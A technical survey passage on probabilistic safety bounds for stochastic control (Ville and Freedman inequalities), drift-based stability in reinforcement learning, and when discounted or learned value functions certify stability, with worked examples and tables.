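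Ville's inequality uses only the average of h, so its bound must hold even when h can make large jumps. For example, a system that starts at h = 5 and jumps once, to either 10 or just below 0 with nearly equal probability, satisfies both conditions with B = 10 but fails almost half the time. The same assumptions therefore cannot give a failure bound below 0.5.

A lower cap on h improves the bound. In *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026), a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 and never falls below 1/2 has at most a 1/3 chance of ever reaching 2, while the usual bound is 1/2. For a barrier function, a floor under B − h is equivalent to a smaller cap on h. If h starts at 5 and can never exceed 7.5, setting B = 7.5 again gives a bound of 1/3.

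Often h has no upper bound, as when it is the distance to an obstacle, which is a common choice. Capping h at B does not generally solve the problem, because noise near the cap can then only lower h, so its average falls there. *Safety-Critical Control for Discrete-time Stochastic Systems with Flexible Safe Bounds* (2025) notes that earlier work of this kind mostly used bounded barrier functions, and gives a more general condition for constructing the supermartingale.

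### Freedman's inequality

*Bounding Stochastic Safety* (Cosner, Culbertson and Ames, 2024) avoids the cap by using David Freedman's 1975 inequality. This instead requires that, in each step, h drops at most δ below its expected value and the variance of h's next value, given the current state, is at most σ².

Let λ be the margin left after any average losses, which is h(x₀) − cK or (1 − α)ᴷh(x₀). Let a = λ/δ, the number of largest possible surprises that fit into this margin, and let v = Kσ²/δ², the total variance over K steps in units of δ². Then

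exit probability ≤ (v/(a + v))^(a+v) × eᵃ.

When h does not fall on average, the proof goes as follows:

1. Let W be the fall in h since the start, divided by δ. W is a supermartingale that starts at 0, and it exceeds a when the system leaves the safe set.
2. Split each change in W into the part one could have predicted and the surprise. The predictable part never raises W, so the running total of the surprises, M, is always at least as large as W. If W exceeds a, M does too.
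3. Each surprise X averages 0 and is at most 1, and the variances add up to at most v. For any such X and any γ > 0, the expected value of exp(γX) is at most exp(g × Var(X)), where g = e^γ − 1 − γ.
4. It follows that exp(γM − g × variance so far) is a supermartingale that starts at 1. When M reaches a, this quantity is at least exp(γa − gv). By the same stopping argument as before, the chance that M ever reaches a within K steps is at most exp(gv − γa).
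5. The choice γ = ln(1 + a/v) makes this expression as small as possible and gives the bound above.

The cap on h kept the supermartingale from going negative. An exponential is always positive, so step 4 works without the cap.

### A worked example

Suppose h starts at 5, never exceeds 10, does not fall on average, and can drop at most δ = 1 below its expected value in any step. A worst-case analysis guarantees safety for only five steps, because h could lose 1 at every step, reaching 0 after the fifth, and the system could then leave the safe set at the sixth.

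The probabilistic bounds on exit within 100 steps are:

| σ | Ville | Freedman |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.003 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.31 |
| 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.49 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.63 |

For σ = 0.1, a is 5 and v is 1, so Freedman's bound is (1/6)⁶ × e⁵ ≈ 0.003. Cosner and colleagues prove that Freedman's bound is no larger than Ville's whenever σ²K ≤ λδ and λ is at most about B − 2.6δ. Here those conditions hold for σ up to 0.22, although Freedman's bound remains smaller until σ reaches about 0.4. Ville's bound is smaller over long horizons. With σ = 0.1, Freedman's bound passes 0.5 after roughly 1,600 steps and keeps rising. When the assumptions of both bounds hold, one can use the smaller one.

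The bound of 0.003 must hold for every kind of noise with the same δ and σ, and some kinds are far riskier than others. If a coin toss moves h up or down by 0.1 at each step, the chance of exit within 100 steps is less than one in five million. If h instead drops by 1 about once in a hundred steps and otherwise rises by about 0.01, the standard deviation is still 0.1, but six drops within the 100 steps cause an exit, and the chance of that is about one in 2,000. An engineer who knows that no surprise exceeds 0.1 can set δ = 0.1, which lowers the bound to 0.00002.

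Cosner and colleagues compared their bound with simulations of x+ = 0.99x + w, where h(x) = x and w averages 0 and lies between −1 and 1. They tried three distributions for w, with 1,000 runs and up to 400 steps. Over unlimited time, the worst-case bound, 1/(1 − 0.99), guarantees only that h stays above −100. Freedman's inequality bounds the probability of each smaller excursion. These bounds were higher than the simulated frequencies, and they call their method conservative in this comparison.

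### A walking robot

The same paper simulates a two-legged robot walking around a circular obstacle. The model treats the robot as an upside-down pendulum of fixed height that takes three steps per second, and the controller chooses where each foot lands. Random disturbances of size up to d_max shift the robot's position. The function h is the distance from the robot's centre of mass to the obstacle's edge. This distance has no upper limit, so the Ville bound does not apply.

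At each step, the controller considers foot placements that keep the expected distance at or above a chosen fraction of the current distance. Among these, it looks for the one closest to the placement that would keep the desired speed. Cosner and colleagues simplify this search by replacing the circle with a tangent line. They ran 5,000 trials and compared the failure rates with their bound for several disturbance sizes and fractions. The bound rises smoothly as the disturbances grow, whereas the worst-case analysis gives only the earliest time at which a collision could occur.

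For this robot, δ = (5/3)d_max and σ² = d_max²/2. δ is the sum of the largest possible disturbance, d_max, and the average size of a disturbance spread evenly over a disc, (2/3)d_max. If the robot starts 20 d_max from the obstacle and its controller never lets the expected distance shrink, Freedman's inequality limits the chance of a collision within ten seconds to about 0.0002. With the same constants, the worst-case analysis cannot rule out a collision at the 13th step, after about four seconds. The main text of the paper instead gives each component of the disturbance a range from −d_max to d_max, which describes a square and would require larger values for both constants.

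### Noise without a limit

Freedman's inequality requires a limit on how large a drop can be, but Gaussian noise allows drops of any size. Cosner and colleagues give an example in which Gaussian noise makes an infinite-horizon guarantee impossible. The next state is x+ = u + w, where u is the action and w is Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the safe set is |x| < 1. Even with the best action, which is always u = 0, the state has about a 32% chance of leaving the set at each step. No controller therefore has more than about a 2% chance of keeping the state safe for ten steps, and the chance of staying safe forever is zero.

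The same reasoning applies whenever the chance of exit at every safe state is at least some fixed p > 0, whatever the action. The chance of staying in the set for K steps is then at most (1 − p)ᴷ, which shrinks to 0. *Probabilistic Control Barrier Functions* (Mestres, Werner and colleagues, 2025) states more broadly that exit is certain if the disturbance is unbounded, but the system x+ = wx, with the same Gaussian w, is a counterexample. If x starts at 0, it stays there. From any other state, |x| shrinks by about 20% per step on average, so |x| is a supermartingale. By Ville's inequality, a system that starts at 0.5 therefore has at least an even chance of staying within 1 of the target forever.

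*Characterization of Safety in Stochastic Difference Inclusions using Barrier Functions* (2025) gives a general bound of this kind. If a non-negative function of the state does not rise on average from any state outside the unsafe set, the chance of ever reaching the unsafe set is at most the function's highest value among the starting states divided by its lowest value among the unsafe ones. In the example x+ = u + w, exit is certain, so this ratio is at least 1 for every such function.

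For finite horizons, Mestres and colleagues require the barrier condition to hold with probability at least 1 − p at each step from a safe state. The system then stays safe for K steps with probability at least (1 − p)ᴷ, even if h has no upper bound and w is unbounded. To be 95% safe over 100 steps, p must be at most about 0.0005. If the designer knows only the mean and variance of the next h, their condition requires the mean to exceed the required value by √((1 − p)/p) standard deviations, which is 44 here. If the next h were known to be Gaussian, 3.3 standard deviations would be enough. The controller must meet this requirement even at the edge of the safe set, where it has to push the state well inwards in a single step. The Ville and Freedman bounds require only that h not fall too much on average.

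Another approach is a probabilistic version of the worst-case planning margin. *Safety Verification of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems via Probabilistic Tube* (2025) finds a tube around the undisturbed path that contains the random path with high probability, and shrinks the safe set by the tube's width. When the controller has only an estimate of the state, *Stochastic Control Barrier Functions under State Estimation* (2026) splits the risk into the chance that the estimated h falls below a threshold and the chance that the true h is negative while the estimate still looks safe. Starting further from the edge reduces the first chance exponentially.

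All these methods give an upper bound on the exit probability. An upper bound of 0.5 could mean that the system is dangerous or that the analysis is loose. *Refined Barrier Conditions for Finite-Time Safety and Reach-Avoid Guarantees in Stochastic Systems* (Xue, Ong and colleagues, 2025) helps to distinguish these cases by giving a lower bound. Its conditions allow polynomials on unbounded state spaces, which earlier conditions for a lower bound excluded by requiring a bounded function.

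### Drift: bounded most of the time

Some systems have no natural safe set, and the only question is whether the state will drift away. The heating and cooling unit that can correct at most 1 degree a minute could not keep up when the sun added 1.1 degrees every minute. Suppose instead that each minute the sun adds either 1.1 degrees or nothing, with equal probability. The worst case is unchanged, but whenever the error is above 1 degree, it now falls by 0.45 degrees a minute on average.

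The error exceeds 2 degrees only after 11 sunny minutes in a row. If the room starts on target, this first happens after 4,094 minutes on average, or almost three days. In the long run, the error is above 2 degrees for about one minute in 2,000. A long enough sunny spell will eventually push the error past any level, so no bounded set is forward invariant, but large errors are rare and the room keeps returning to smaller ones.

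Hajek (1982), in *Hitting-time and occupation-time bounds implied by drift analysis with applications*, derived exponential bounds on how long a random sequence takes to reach a given level and how much time it spends there. The bounds apply if the sequence falls by at least a fixed amount on average whenever it is above a fixed level, and if its jumps become exponentially less likely as their size increases. The second condition always holds when the jumps never exceed a fixed size.

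Average drift alone is a poor predictor of how high the state will go. For example, one queue gains a job with probability 0.4 at each step and otherwise loses one, if it has any. Its average drift is −0.2 jobs per step, and in the long run it holds 20 or more jobs about 0.03% of the time. A second queue gains 1,000 jobs at once with probability 0.0008 and otherwise loses one, if it has any. Its drift is almost the same, but it holds 20 or more jobs about 80% of the time because each batch takes so long to clear.

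Shah, Xie and Xu applied these conditions to reinforcement learning in *Stable Reinforcement Learning with Unbounded State Space* (2020). They assume that, under the optimal policy, some function V falls by at least a fixed amount on average whenever it is above a certain level. V must also grow without limit as the state moves away from the origin, and no action may change V or the state by more than a fixed amount in one step. Their example is a server that can work on only one of two queues at a time, with queue lengths q₁ and q₂. If the server always serves the longer queue and has enough capacity for both, V = √(q₁² + q₂²) satisfies the conditions.

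A policy is called stable if, for every θ > 0, there is a bounded set such that the long-run chance of being outside it is at most θ and the expected time to return to it stays bounded. A smaller θ generally requires a larger set. If the Lyapunov function V also grows at least in proportion to the distance from the origin, the chance of being at least b from the origin falls exponentially with b. Even then, the system can still leave the set, so stability does not protect a machine that a single excursion would destroy.

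A policy trained in advance on finitely many samples may not be stable, because the system will eventually reach states that training never covered. Shah and colleagues point out that in such states the server might work on an empty queue while the other queue grows. Learning during operation does not solve the problem by itself. *Learning to Stabilize Online Reinforcement Learning in Unbounded State Spaces* (Pavse, Zurek and colleagues, 2023) found that deep reinforcement learning that directly minimises the distance to the target during operation often produces policies that let the system drift far away.

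Shah and colleagues' algorithm instead makes a new plan at every state. It simulates a tree of possible futures, estimates the value of each action and picks an action at random, strongly favouring those with high estimates. It does not need V as an input. The resulting policy is stable if the estimates are accurate enough and the algorithm favours high ones strongly enough. The required accuracy depends on the drift of V, which is usually unknown, so another version of the algorithm tightens its settings whenever the state's distance from the origin reaches log² t at time t. With that version, either the policy becomes stable or the distance grows no faster than log² t.

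Shah and colleagues argue that assuming a Lyapunov function is not restrictive, because every policy that keeps returning to a bounded region in finite expected time has one. This does not imply the limit on jumps, which they assume separately. They also assume that rewards are bounded and that, wherever actions differ in value, the best ones are worth more than the rest by at least a fixed amount. This last assumption fails for some bounded rewards. Suppose the server receives a reward of 1 at each step when at most 10 jobs are waiting and 0 otherwise, with γ = 0.9. With 1,000 jobs waiting, it receives no reward for at least 990 steps, so every action is worth less than 10⁻⁴⁰. The advantage of serving the right queue shrinks towards zero as the queues grow, so the theorem does not apply.

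## Can a learned value function serve as the Lyapunov function?

Most of the proofs so far start from a known function V. A reinforcement learner often already estimates a function of the state, the value function J, which is the discounted sum of future costs. (If the learner works with rewards, J is minus the discounted sum of rewards, shifted so that it is 0 at the target.) If J fell at every step, training would produce a stability proof along with the policy. Whether J falls depends on the discount factor γ, the costs and how accurately the learner has estimated J.

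### What discounting does to the decrease

Without discounting, the total cost from x is the cost ℓ of the present step plus the total cost from the next state, so J(x) = ℓ + J(x+). Therefore

J(x+) − J(x) = −ℓ.

J falls at each step by exactly the cost of that step, as xᵀPx did for linear systems.

This helps only if the cost is positive away from the target. Suppose x+ = 2x + u and the only cost is the control effort u². The optimal policy is u = 0, so the value function J is 0 everywhere while the state doubles at every step. *Near-optimal control of discrete-time nonlinear systems with stability guarantees* (Granzotto, 2019) quotes Rudolf Kalman's complaint that engineers often assume, "tacitly and incorrectly", that optimal control makes a system stable.

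With discounting, J(x) = ℓ + γJ(x+). Solving for J(x+) and subtracting J(x) gives

J(x+) − J(x) = [(1 − γ)J(x) − ℓ]/γ.

J now falls only where ℓ is greater than (1 − γ)J(x). The identity holds for any policy, optimal or not, as long as J is that policy's value function.

(1 − γ)J(x) is a weighted average of the present and all future costs, because the weights (1 − γ)γᵏ add up to 1. J therefore falls when the present cost is above this average and rises when higher future costs pull the average above the present cost. Suppose a plan costs 1 now, 4 at the next step and nothing afterwards. Without discounting, J goes from 5 to 4 to 0. With γ = 0.5, it goes from 3 to 4 to 0, so it rises at first even though the system still reaches its target. A pendulum that has to swing away from its target to gain momentum can have costs that rise and then fall in this way.

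Since costs are never negative, the identity also implies that J(x+) is at most J(x)/γ, so with γ = 0.99, J can grow by up to about 1% per step. For a linear system with quadratic costs, J proves the stability of a different system, in which every next state is multiplied by √γ, so the real system could still diverge.

### How close to 1 does the discount factor have to be?

Gaitsgory, Grüne and colleagues (2016), in *Stabilization with discounted optimal control*, give a simple condition. Suppose J(x) is never more than C times the smallest cost that any action could incur at x. Then ℓ is at least J(x)/C, and the identity gives

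J(x+) ≤ ρJ(x), with ρ = (C − 1)/(Cγ).

This ρ is below 1 exactly when C is less than 1/(1 − γ). With γ = 0.99, this means the total discounted future cost must be less than 100 times the cost of the present step.

One can find a suitable C without knowing J. Suppose that, from every state, some sequence of actions keeps the cost k steps later below Kσᵏ times the smallest present cost, where σ is less than 1. Then C = K/(1 − γσ) works, and the condition becomes

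γ > (K − 1)/(K − σ).

K measures how much the cost may have to rise before it falls. If K = 1, every positive γ is large enough. If K = 2 and σ = 0.5, γ must exceed 0.67, and if K = 10 and σ = 0.9, it must exceed 0.989.

A more general result comes from Postoyan, Busoniu and colleagues (2017), in *Stability Analysis of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Optimal Control with Discounted Cost*. They make two main assumptions about a system without disturbances under an optimal policy:

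- **Controllability:** from every state, the lowest possible undiscounted cost is finite, and it has an upper bound that shrinks to 0 as the state approaches the target.
- **Detectability:** the cost cannot stay near 0 while the state stays far from the target.

The second assumption allows some steps to cost nothing. Suppose the state has two coordinates, the next state is (x₂, 0) and the cost is x₁². From (0, 1) the system moves to (1, 0) at no cost, so the undiscounted J is 1 at both states and does not fall. Adding W(x) = x₂²/2 solves the problem, since J + W falls from 1.5 to 1. Formally, detectability requires a non-negative function W with

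W(x+) − W(x) ≤ ℓ − w(x),

where w(x) is 0 at the target and grows with the distance from it. *Robust Recurrence of Discrete-Time Infinite-Horizon Stochastic Optimal Control with Discounted Cost* (2025) notes that a linear system with quadratic costs has such a W if every motion that costs nothing dies out by itself.

Adding this inequality to the identity for J shows that J + W increases by at most (1 − γ)J(x)/γ − w(x) in one step. The first term comes from discounting and vanishes as γ approaches 1. If J(x) is at most a|x|² and w(x) is at least b|x|², then J + W falls everywhere whenever γ > a/(a + b), and the state converges to the target. *Stability analysis of optimal control problems with time-dependent costs* (Benahmed, Postoyan and colleagues, 2022) uses the same sum as its Lyapunov function for costs that can change over time, with discounting as a special case.

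Without such matching bounds, Postoyan and colleagues prove a weaker property. For any bounded region of starting states and any tolerance, a γ close enough to 1 brings the state from that region to within the tolerance of the target, though the state may never reach the target. Suppose a well-insulated room keeps its temperature unless the controller changes it, so x+ = x + u, and the cost is x² + |u|. Reducing the error x by a small amount d adds d to the cost now and lowers the cost of every later step by about 2xd, for a discounted total of 2xdγ/(1 − γ). The correction therefore reduces the total cost only while |x| is above (1 − γ)/(2γ). The optimal policy reduces the error to this value and then leaves it there. With γ = 0.5, the room stays half a degree off target, and with γ = 0.9, about 0.06 degrees. *Stability of infinite-horizon optimal control with discounted cost*, a conference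 precursor to the 2017 paper, applies the framework to bounded costs as well.

Many rewards measure profit or energy use instead of distance from a target, so the cost can be negative at some states. For such problems, Zanon and Gros (2021) add a function λ to J in *A New Dissipativity Condition for Asymptotic Stability of Discounted Economic MPC*. Earlier work required ℓ + λ(x) − γλ(x+) to be positive away from the target, but this does not guarantee stability. For example, the system x+ = 2x + u with cost x² + u² satisfies the condition with λ = 0 for every γ, yet the optimal policy lets the state diverge when γ is small. Zanon and Gros also require ℓ + λ(x) − λ(x+) to exceed (1 − γ)J(x+) away from the target, which makes J + λ fall at every step.

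### An example with a known threshold

For x+ = 2x + u with cost x² + u², we can calculate exactly which discount factors give a stable closed loop. The value function has the form J(x) = Px². The optimal action minimizes u² + γP(2x + u)², so

u = −2γPx/(1 + γP) and x+ = 2x/(1 + γP).

Substituting this action into J(x) = ℓ + γJ(x+) gives γP² + (1 − 5γ)P − 1 = 0, and P is the positive root. The state shrinks exactly when γP > 1, which is equivalent to γ > 1/3.

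| γ | Optimal action | Next state | ℓ | (1 − γ)J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.62x | 1.38x | 1.38x² | 1.79x² |
| 1/3 | −x | x | 2x² | 2x² |
| 0.5 | −1.28x | 0.72x | 2.64x² | 1.78x² |
| 0.9 | −1.58x | 0.42x | 3.49x² | 0.42x² |
| 1 | −1.62x | 0.38x | 3.62x² | 0 |

At γ = 1/3, the policy applies just enough control effort to hold the state where it is. At smaller γ, it lets the state grow, because the higher future costs are so heavily discounted that avoiding them isn't worth the effort. J is still finite, so a finite value function is not evidence of stability.

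J is a multiple of x², so it falls whenever |x| does. It is therefore a Lyapunov function for every γ above 1/3. But the standard test for linear systems, a set of matrix inequalities from the 2017 paper, certifies stability only for γ above 0.8090. The entire gap comes from three simplifications in the test.

The test uses the undiscounted value function, for which P = 2 + √5 ≈ 4.24, and here it reduces to γ > P/(P + 1) = 0.8090. Three simplifications raise this threshold. First, the test replaces ℓ/γ in the identity with the smaller ℓ. Undoing this lowers the threshold to 1 − 1/P, or about 0.764. Second, the test uses the undiscounted J, which is larger than the discounted one. Using the discounted J lowers the threshold to 0.75. Third, the inequalities have to hold for every action, even u = 0, so they use only the x² part of the cost. Including the policy's control effort lowers the threshold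 to 1/3, so this third simplification causes most of the gap.

In systems with more than one coordinate, J can rise even when the loop is stable. Gaitsgory and colleagues give a two-coordinate example where the loop is stable for γ above about 0.311, but J falls at every state only for γ above about 0.334. For discount factors in between, the state spirals towards the target and J rises during part of each turn.

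The range can be much wider. In an example from *Discounted LQR* (de Brusse, Daafouz and colleagues, 2025), J falls at every state only when γ is at least 0.97, but the loop is stable for every γ above 0.12. It is also stable for γ below 0.02, because the system settles by itself if left alone and the controller hardly acts when γ is that small. Between 0.02 and 0.12, the controller acts on the next few costs and destabilizes the system. Raising γ can therefore turn a stable loop into an unstable one, although a γ close enough to 1 always gives a stable loop in the problems the paper studies.

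They also give a test that does not require J to fall. It shows that the state cannot grow or keep its size along any direction, and it certifies their example for γ of 0.30 or more. For x+ = 2x + u it gives the exact threshold of 1/3. A further test, which adds a suitable quadratic function to γJ, succeeds exactly when the closed loop is stable. The added function may be negative at some states, which the 2017 test doesn't allow. If the system's matrices are known, computing the eigenvalues of the closed loop is an easier way to check stability, so these tests are mainly useful when a learner has estimated J. When the optimal policy is unstable, de Brusse and colleagues construct stable policies whose cost is close to optimal.

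### Letting the function rise for a few steps

If J rises for a few steps and then falls further than it rose, we can look several steps ahead. Long, Cortés and Atanasov (2025), in *Certifying Stability of Reinforcement Learning Policies using Generalized Lyapunov Functions*, apply this idea to reinforcement learning, using a definition that Fürnsinn and colleagues introduced in 2023. A generalized Lyapunov function V is continuous, 0 at the target and positive elsewhere. At every state x₀ other than the target, its values at the next M states satisfy

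(σ₁V(x₁) + σ₂V(x₂) + … + σ_M V(x_M))/M < V(x₀),

where the weights σᵢ are non-negative and average at least 1. They may depend on x₀. With M = 1, this is the ordinary decrease condition.

The weighted average of the next M values is below V(x₀), so at least one of those values must be too. Repeating the argument from that state gives a sequence of decreasing values, at most M steps apart. Under reasonable continuity assumptions, these values go to 0 and the state converges to the target. In the plan with costs 1, 4 and 0, J went from 3 to 4 to 0 with γ = 0.5. With M = 2 and both weights equal to 1, the average of the next two values is 2, which is below 3, so the condition holds at the initial state.

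Long and colleagues extend the 2017 matrix test to several steps. For x+ = 2x + u, they report that M = 2 lowers the certified threshold on γ from 0.8090 to 0.6229, with weights 1.54 and 0.46, and that larger M brings it closer to the true threshold of 1/3. However, the matrix conditions printed in their theorem are too weak. In the same example, weights 0.2 and 1.8 also satisfy these conditions, so the theorem would imply stability for every γ above about 0.08, although the state diverges for γ below 1/3. We can trust the value 0.6229 here only because we know the true threshold. This problem does not affect the definition of a generalized Lyapunov function.

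### Experiments with trained policies

For nonlinear systems, Long and colleagues start with a policy already trained by a standard algorithm and its learned value function. To construct V, they subtract the value function's value at the target, take the absolute value of the difference, and add a correction computed by a small neural network and a small multiple of |x|², which keeps V positive away from the target. A second network chooses the weights σᵢ for each state. Training simulates the policy for M steps from random starting states x₀ and penalizes both networks wherever the weighted average of V over those steps isn't at least 2% below V(x₀).

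Their first system is a pendulum whose motor is too weak to lift it directly, so it has to swing back and forth to gain momentum. According to the paper, earlier methods could usually verify stability only in a small region around the upright position. The second system is a cart that has to swing up a pole and balance it. The policies come from three algorithms, PPO, SAC and TD-MPC:

| System | Policies | M | Test states | States that meet the condition |
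|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | PPO, SAC, TD-MPC | 15 | 10,000 | 100% |
| Cart and pole | SAC, TD-MPC | 20 | 1,000,000 | 100% |

The cart has no PPO entry because that policy failed to balance the pole from some starting states.

These results are strong statistical evidence, but they do not prove stability. If none of 10,000 independent random states violates the condition, we can be 95% confident that violations make up less than about 0.03% of the sampled region. A violating region smaller than that could still contain states from which the pendulum never settles. The experiments also leave out a ball around the target, with radius 0.05 for the pendulum and 0.5 for the cart, because trained policies often settle near the target rather than exactly on it. The condition therefore does not establish how the system behaves inside that ball.

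In a second set of experiments, the researchers train a policy and V together, with fixed weights, and use a neural-network verifier to check the condition over a whole region. This proves convergence from every state in a sublevel set of V. The volume of this certified set grows with M:

| System | M = 1 | M = 2 | M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | 42.87 | 76.68 | 89.59 |
| Vehicle following a path | 21.81 | 23.42 | 23.93 |
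| Drone moving in a vertical plane | 103.26 | 109.45 | 113.53 |

The certified set more than doubles for the pendulum but grows by only about 10% for the other two systems. Verification takes longer because the verifier must bound several future states instead of one.

The V in these proofs is a separate function, not a value function, and is trained together with a small policy network to pass the verifier. The functions built from learned value functions have passed only the sampling tests, and Long and colleagues say that formally verifying them, together with their learned weights, is still computationally challenging.

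### What the extra steps cost in safety

A multi-step condition proves convergence, but it no longer makes the sublevel set forward invariant. A state that starts at V = b can leave the set for up to M − 1 steps before it returns. If the set is meant to keep a robot away from a wall, the robot could hit the wall during those steps.

To restore the safety guarantee, we need to know how far V can rise before the state returns. Suppose V can grow by at most a factor g ≥ 1 in each step. After i steps, V is at most gⁱ times its starting value. A state below the starting level occurs by step M at the latest, so the highest value before that is at most

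g^(M−1) × V(x₀).

The next excursion starts from a lower level, so the same bound holds for all time. The safe set must therefore contain every state with V up to g^(M−1)b, where b is the highest starting level. With M = 15, V can reach 3.8 times its starting value if the growth factor g is 1.1, and 292 times if g is 1.5.

If V is the exact value function and costs are never negative, the discounted Bellman identity gives g = 1/γ. With γ = 0.99 and M = 15, J can then reach at most 1.15 times its starting value, which is a modest increase. With γ = 0.9, it can reach 4.4 times its starting value. This bound doesn't apply to the functions that Long and colleagues trained, because a neural correction added to J can grow faster than J.

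The weights also limit how far V can rise. No term in the weighted average is negative, so V(xᵢ) is less than (M/σᵢ)V(x₀) whenever σᵢ is positive. For the pendulum with M = 2, the weights were 0.4 and 1.6, so V could rise to almost five times its starting value after one step. With M = 3 and weights of 0.3, 1.5 and 1.2, it could rise to almost ten times. The pendulum converges from any state in the larger certified set, but because V can rise, it may leave the set temporarily.

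Long and colleagues' verifier also checks that the next M states stay inside a fixed box. At least one of these states is back in the certified set, where the same check applies again, so the system never leaves the box. This proves safety if every state in the box is safe.

If the weights are constant and average exactly 1, we can also recover a forward-invariant set. For M = 2, let

U(x) = V(x) + (σ₂/2)V(x+).

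In one step, U changes by (σ₁V(x₁) + σ₂V(x₂))/2 − V(x₀), which is negative by the multi-step condition. U is therefore an ordinary Lyapunov function, and its sublevel sets are forward invariant. For general M, the factor on V(xⱼ) in U is (σⱼ₊₁ + … + σ_M)/M. The set where U ≤ b lies inside the set where V ≤ b and leaves out the states whose next few steps would take V too high.

Long and colleagues propose a similar sum with factors that shrink geometrically, but their sum can rise. Suppose the weights are 0.4 and 1.6 and V goes from 1 to 4 to 0, which the multi-step condition allows. Their formula multiplies V(x+) by less than 0.2, so the sum rises from less than 1.8 to 4. With the factor of 0.8 from the formula above, the sum falls from 4.2 to 4.

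### Errors in the learned value function

A learned value function satisfies the Bellman equation only approximately. Let Ĵ be the learned function and e(x) the error in its equation, so that Ĵ(x) = ℓ + γĴ(x+) + e(x). The change in one step is then

Ĵ(x+) − Ĵ(x) = [(1 − γ)Ĵ(x) − ℓ − e(x)]/γ.

If Ĵ is too low at x compared with the next state, e(x) is negative and adds to the rise. Suppose the size of e(x) never exceeds ē and Ĵ(x) is at most Cℓ. Then

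Ĵ(x+) ≤ ρĴ(x) + ē/γ, with ρ = (C − 1)/(Cγ).

The error therefore has the same effect as a disturbance with one-step rise bound c = ē/γ. If ρ is below 1, the ultimate bound c/(1 − ρ) becomes

ē/(1/C − (1 − γ)).

Discounting reduces the margin available for learning errors. With C = 5, the ultimate bound is 5.3ē for γ = 0.99, 10ē for γ = 0.9 and 20ē for γ = 0.85. At γ = 0.8, no margin is left. If we know only that Ĵ is within η of the policy's true value function everywhere, ē can be as large as (1 + γ)η. The ultimate bound limits the distance from the target only if Ĵ is also non-negative and grows with that distance.

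An error that shrinks near the target does less harm. Gaitsgory and colleagues study approximately optimal policies and measure how far each action falls short of the best one. If the shortfall is at most a fraction δ of J, and δ is less than 1/C − (1 − γ), the state still converges to the target. With C = 5 and γ = 0.9, the shortfall can be anything below 10% of J. If there is also a constant error, the state converges only to a neighbourhood of the target.

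Postoyan, Granzotto and colleagues (2019), in *Stability guarantees for nonlinear discrete-time systems controlled by approximate value iteration*, analyse value iteration, which repeatedly applies the Bellman equation to improve an estimate of J. They allow for errors from estimating J, choosing the best action, and stopping early, all of which add to the change in Ĵ + W. If these errors are small enough and γ is close enough to 1, states that start in a certain region converge to a neighbourhood of the target. In principle, the theorem gives limits on γ and the errors, but the researchers expect these limits to be conservative and suggest using the result qualitatively when the functions in its assumptions are hard to determine.

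Two other papers examine how long such algorithms have to run. *Policy iteration for discrete-time systems with discounted costs* (De Brusse, Postoyan and colleagues, 2024) shows that alternating between evaluating a policy and improving it produces stable policies after enough iterations if γ is large enough, even when the first policy is unstable. *Value iteration with stopping criterion* (2026) examines when to stop the algorithm from the 2019 paper so that the resulting policy is stable and close to optimal.

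A value function can also be exact for a model that differs from the real system. Moldenhauer, Worthmann and colleagues (2026), in *Discounted MPC and infinite-horizon optimal control under plant-model mismatch*, compute an optimal policy on a model and apply it to the real system. They assume the model is exact at the target and its error grows at most in proportion to the size of the state and action. For an infinite planning horizon, the policy is stable if B(1 − γ) plus a term for the model error is less than 1, where B is the largest ratio of the undiscounted J to the state-dependent part of the present cost. The result applies to starting states in a sublevel set of J where the model-error bound holds.

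Discounting uses up part of this margin, but it also makes J less sensitive to model errors because it gives less weight to prediction errors that accumulate over many steps. In the pendulum example, B is about 9.6, so γ = 0.95 uses 0.48 of the available 1, but the policy can tolerate a larger model error than with γ = 1 when the planning horizon is long. The guarantee covers the example's relative model error of about 0.0000015 for every horizon of at least 45 steps, while an earlier bound covered only a small range of horizons. That error comes only from the numerical method used to simulate the pendulum. The example does not include errors in the pendulum's mass, length or friction.

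## What does a bounded reward take away from the guarantee?

Most of the costs so far, such as x², grow without limit as the state moves away from its target. People who train robots often bound the reward instead, because a few extreme values can ruin learning. In *Sufficiency of Zeroth-Order Reward Shaping for Policy Gradient in Stabilization Control*, Zhang, Wang and Gao (2026) trained a simulated two-link pendulum and robot arm to reach a target position and hold still there. With a heavy penalty on squared speed, the pendulum held its target for 0.018 seconds and the arm for 0.008. Capping the squared speed at 4 raised these times to 5.72 and 9.46 seconds. Without the cap, a few fast movements of the pendulum produced returns as low as minus three million, and the network that estimates the value function had to fit them. Removing the speed penalty worked better than capping it, with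 hold times of 6.87 and 14.58 seconds.

Other designers bound the whole reward from the start. *Contraction-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Nonlinear Control with Statistical Robustness* (2025) keeps it between 0 and 1 because earlier work found that bounded rewards make learning more numerically stable. *Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations* (2026) replaces penalties for jerky or power-hungry motion with bounded rewards for smooth and economical motion. Its training method scales rewards down when the robot breaks a constraint, which would also shrink any penalties and so favour breaking the constraint.

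We turn a bounded reward into a cost ℓ by subtracting it from its highest possible value, so ℓ lies between 0 and some ℓmax. The bounds and the example in the next three subsections are our own calculations from the identity J(x) = ℓ + γJ(x+).

### A ceiling on the value function

If no step can cost more than ℓmax, then

J(x) ≤ ℓmax(1 + γ + γ² + …) = ℓmax/(1 − γ).

With ℓmax = 1 and γ = 0.99, J never exceeds 100, however far away the state is.

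Distant states therefore look almost alike. Suppose each step costs 1 until the system reaches a target region, where it stays at no cost. A state n steps away has J = 100(1 − 0.99ⁿ):

| Steps to the target region | J |
|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6 |
| 100 | 63.4 |
| 500 | 99.3 |
| 1,000 | 99.996 |

The values of J at the last two states differ by less than 1% of the ceiling. If a learner's estimates of J are off by 1, they cannot show which state is closer to the target.

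The ceiling also weakens the guarantee that sublevel sets provide. The set where J ≤ 100 contains every state, so it is forward invariant under every policy, and its invariance does not establish safety. Sublevel sets can also be unbounded at levels well below the ceiling. If a policy can return from any distance within ten steps, J is at most 9.6 everywhere, so the set where J ≤ 9.6 again contains every state. Staying in such a set does not keep the state near the target, as in the earlier example of x+ = 1/x, which used a different bounded function.

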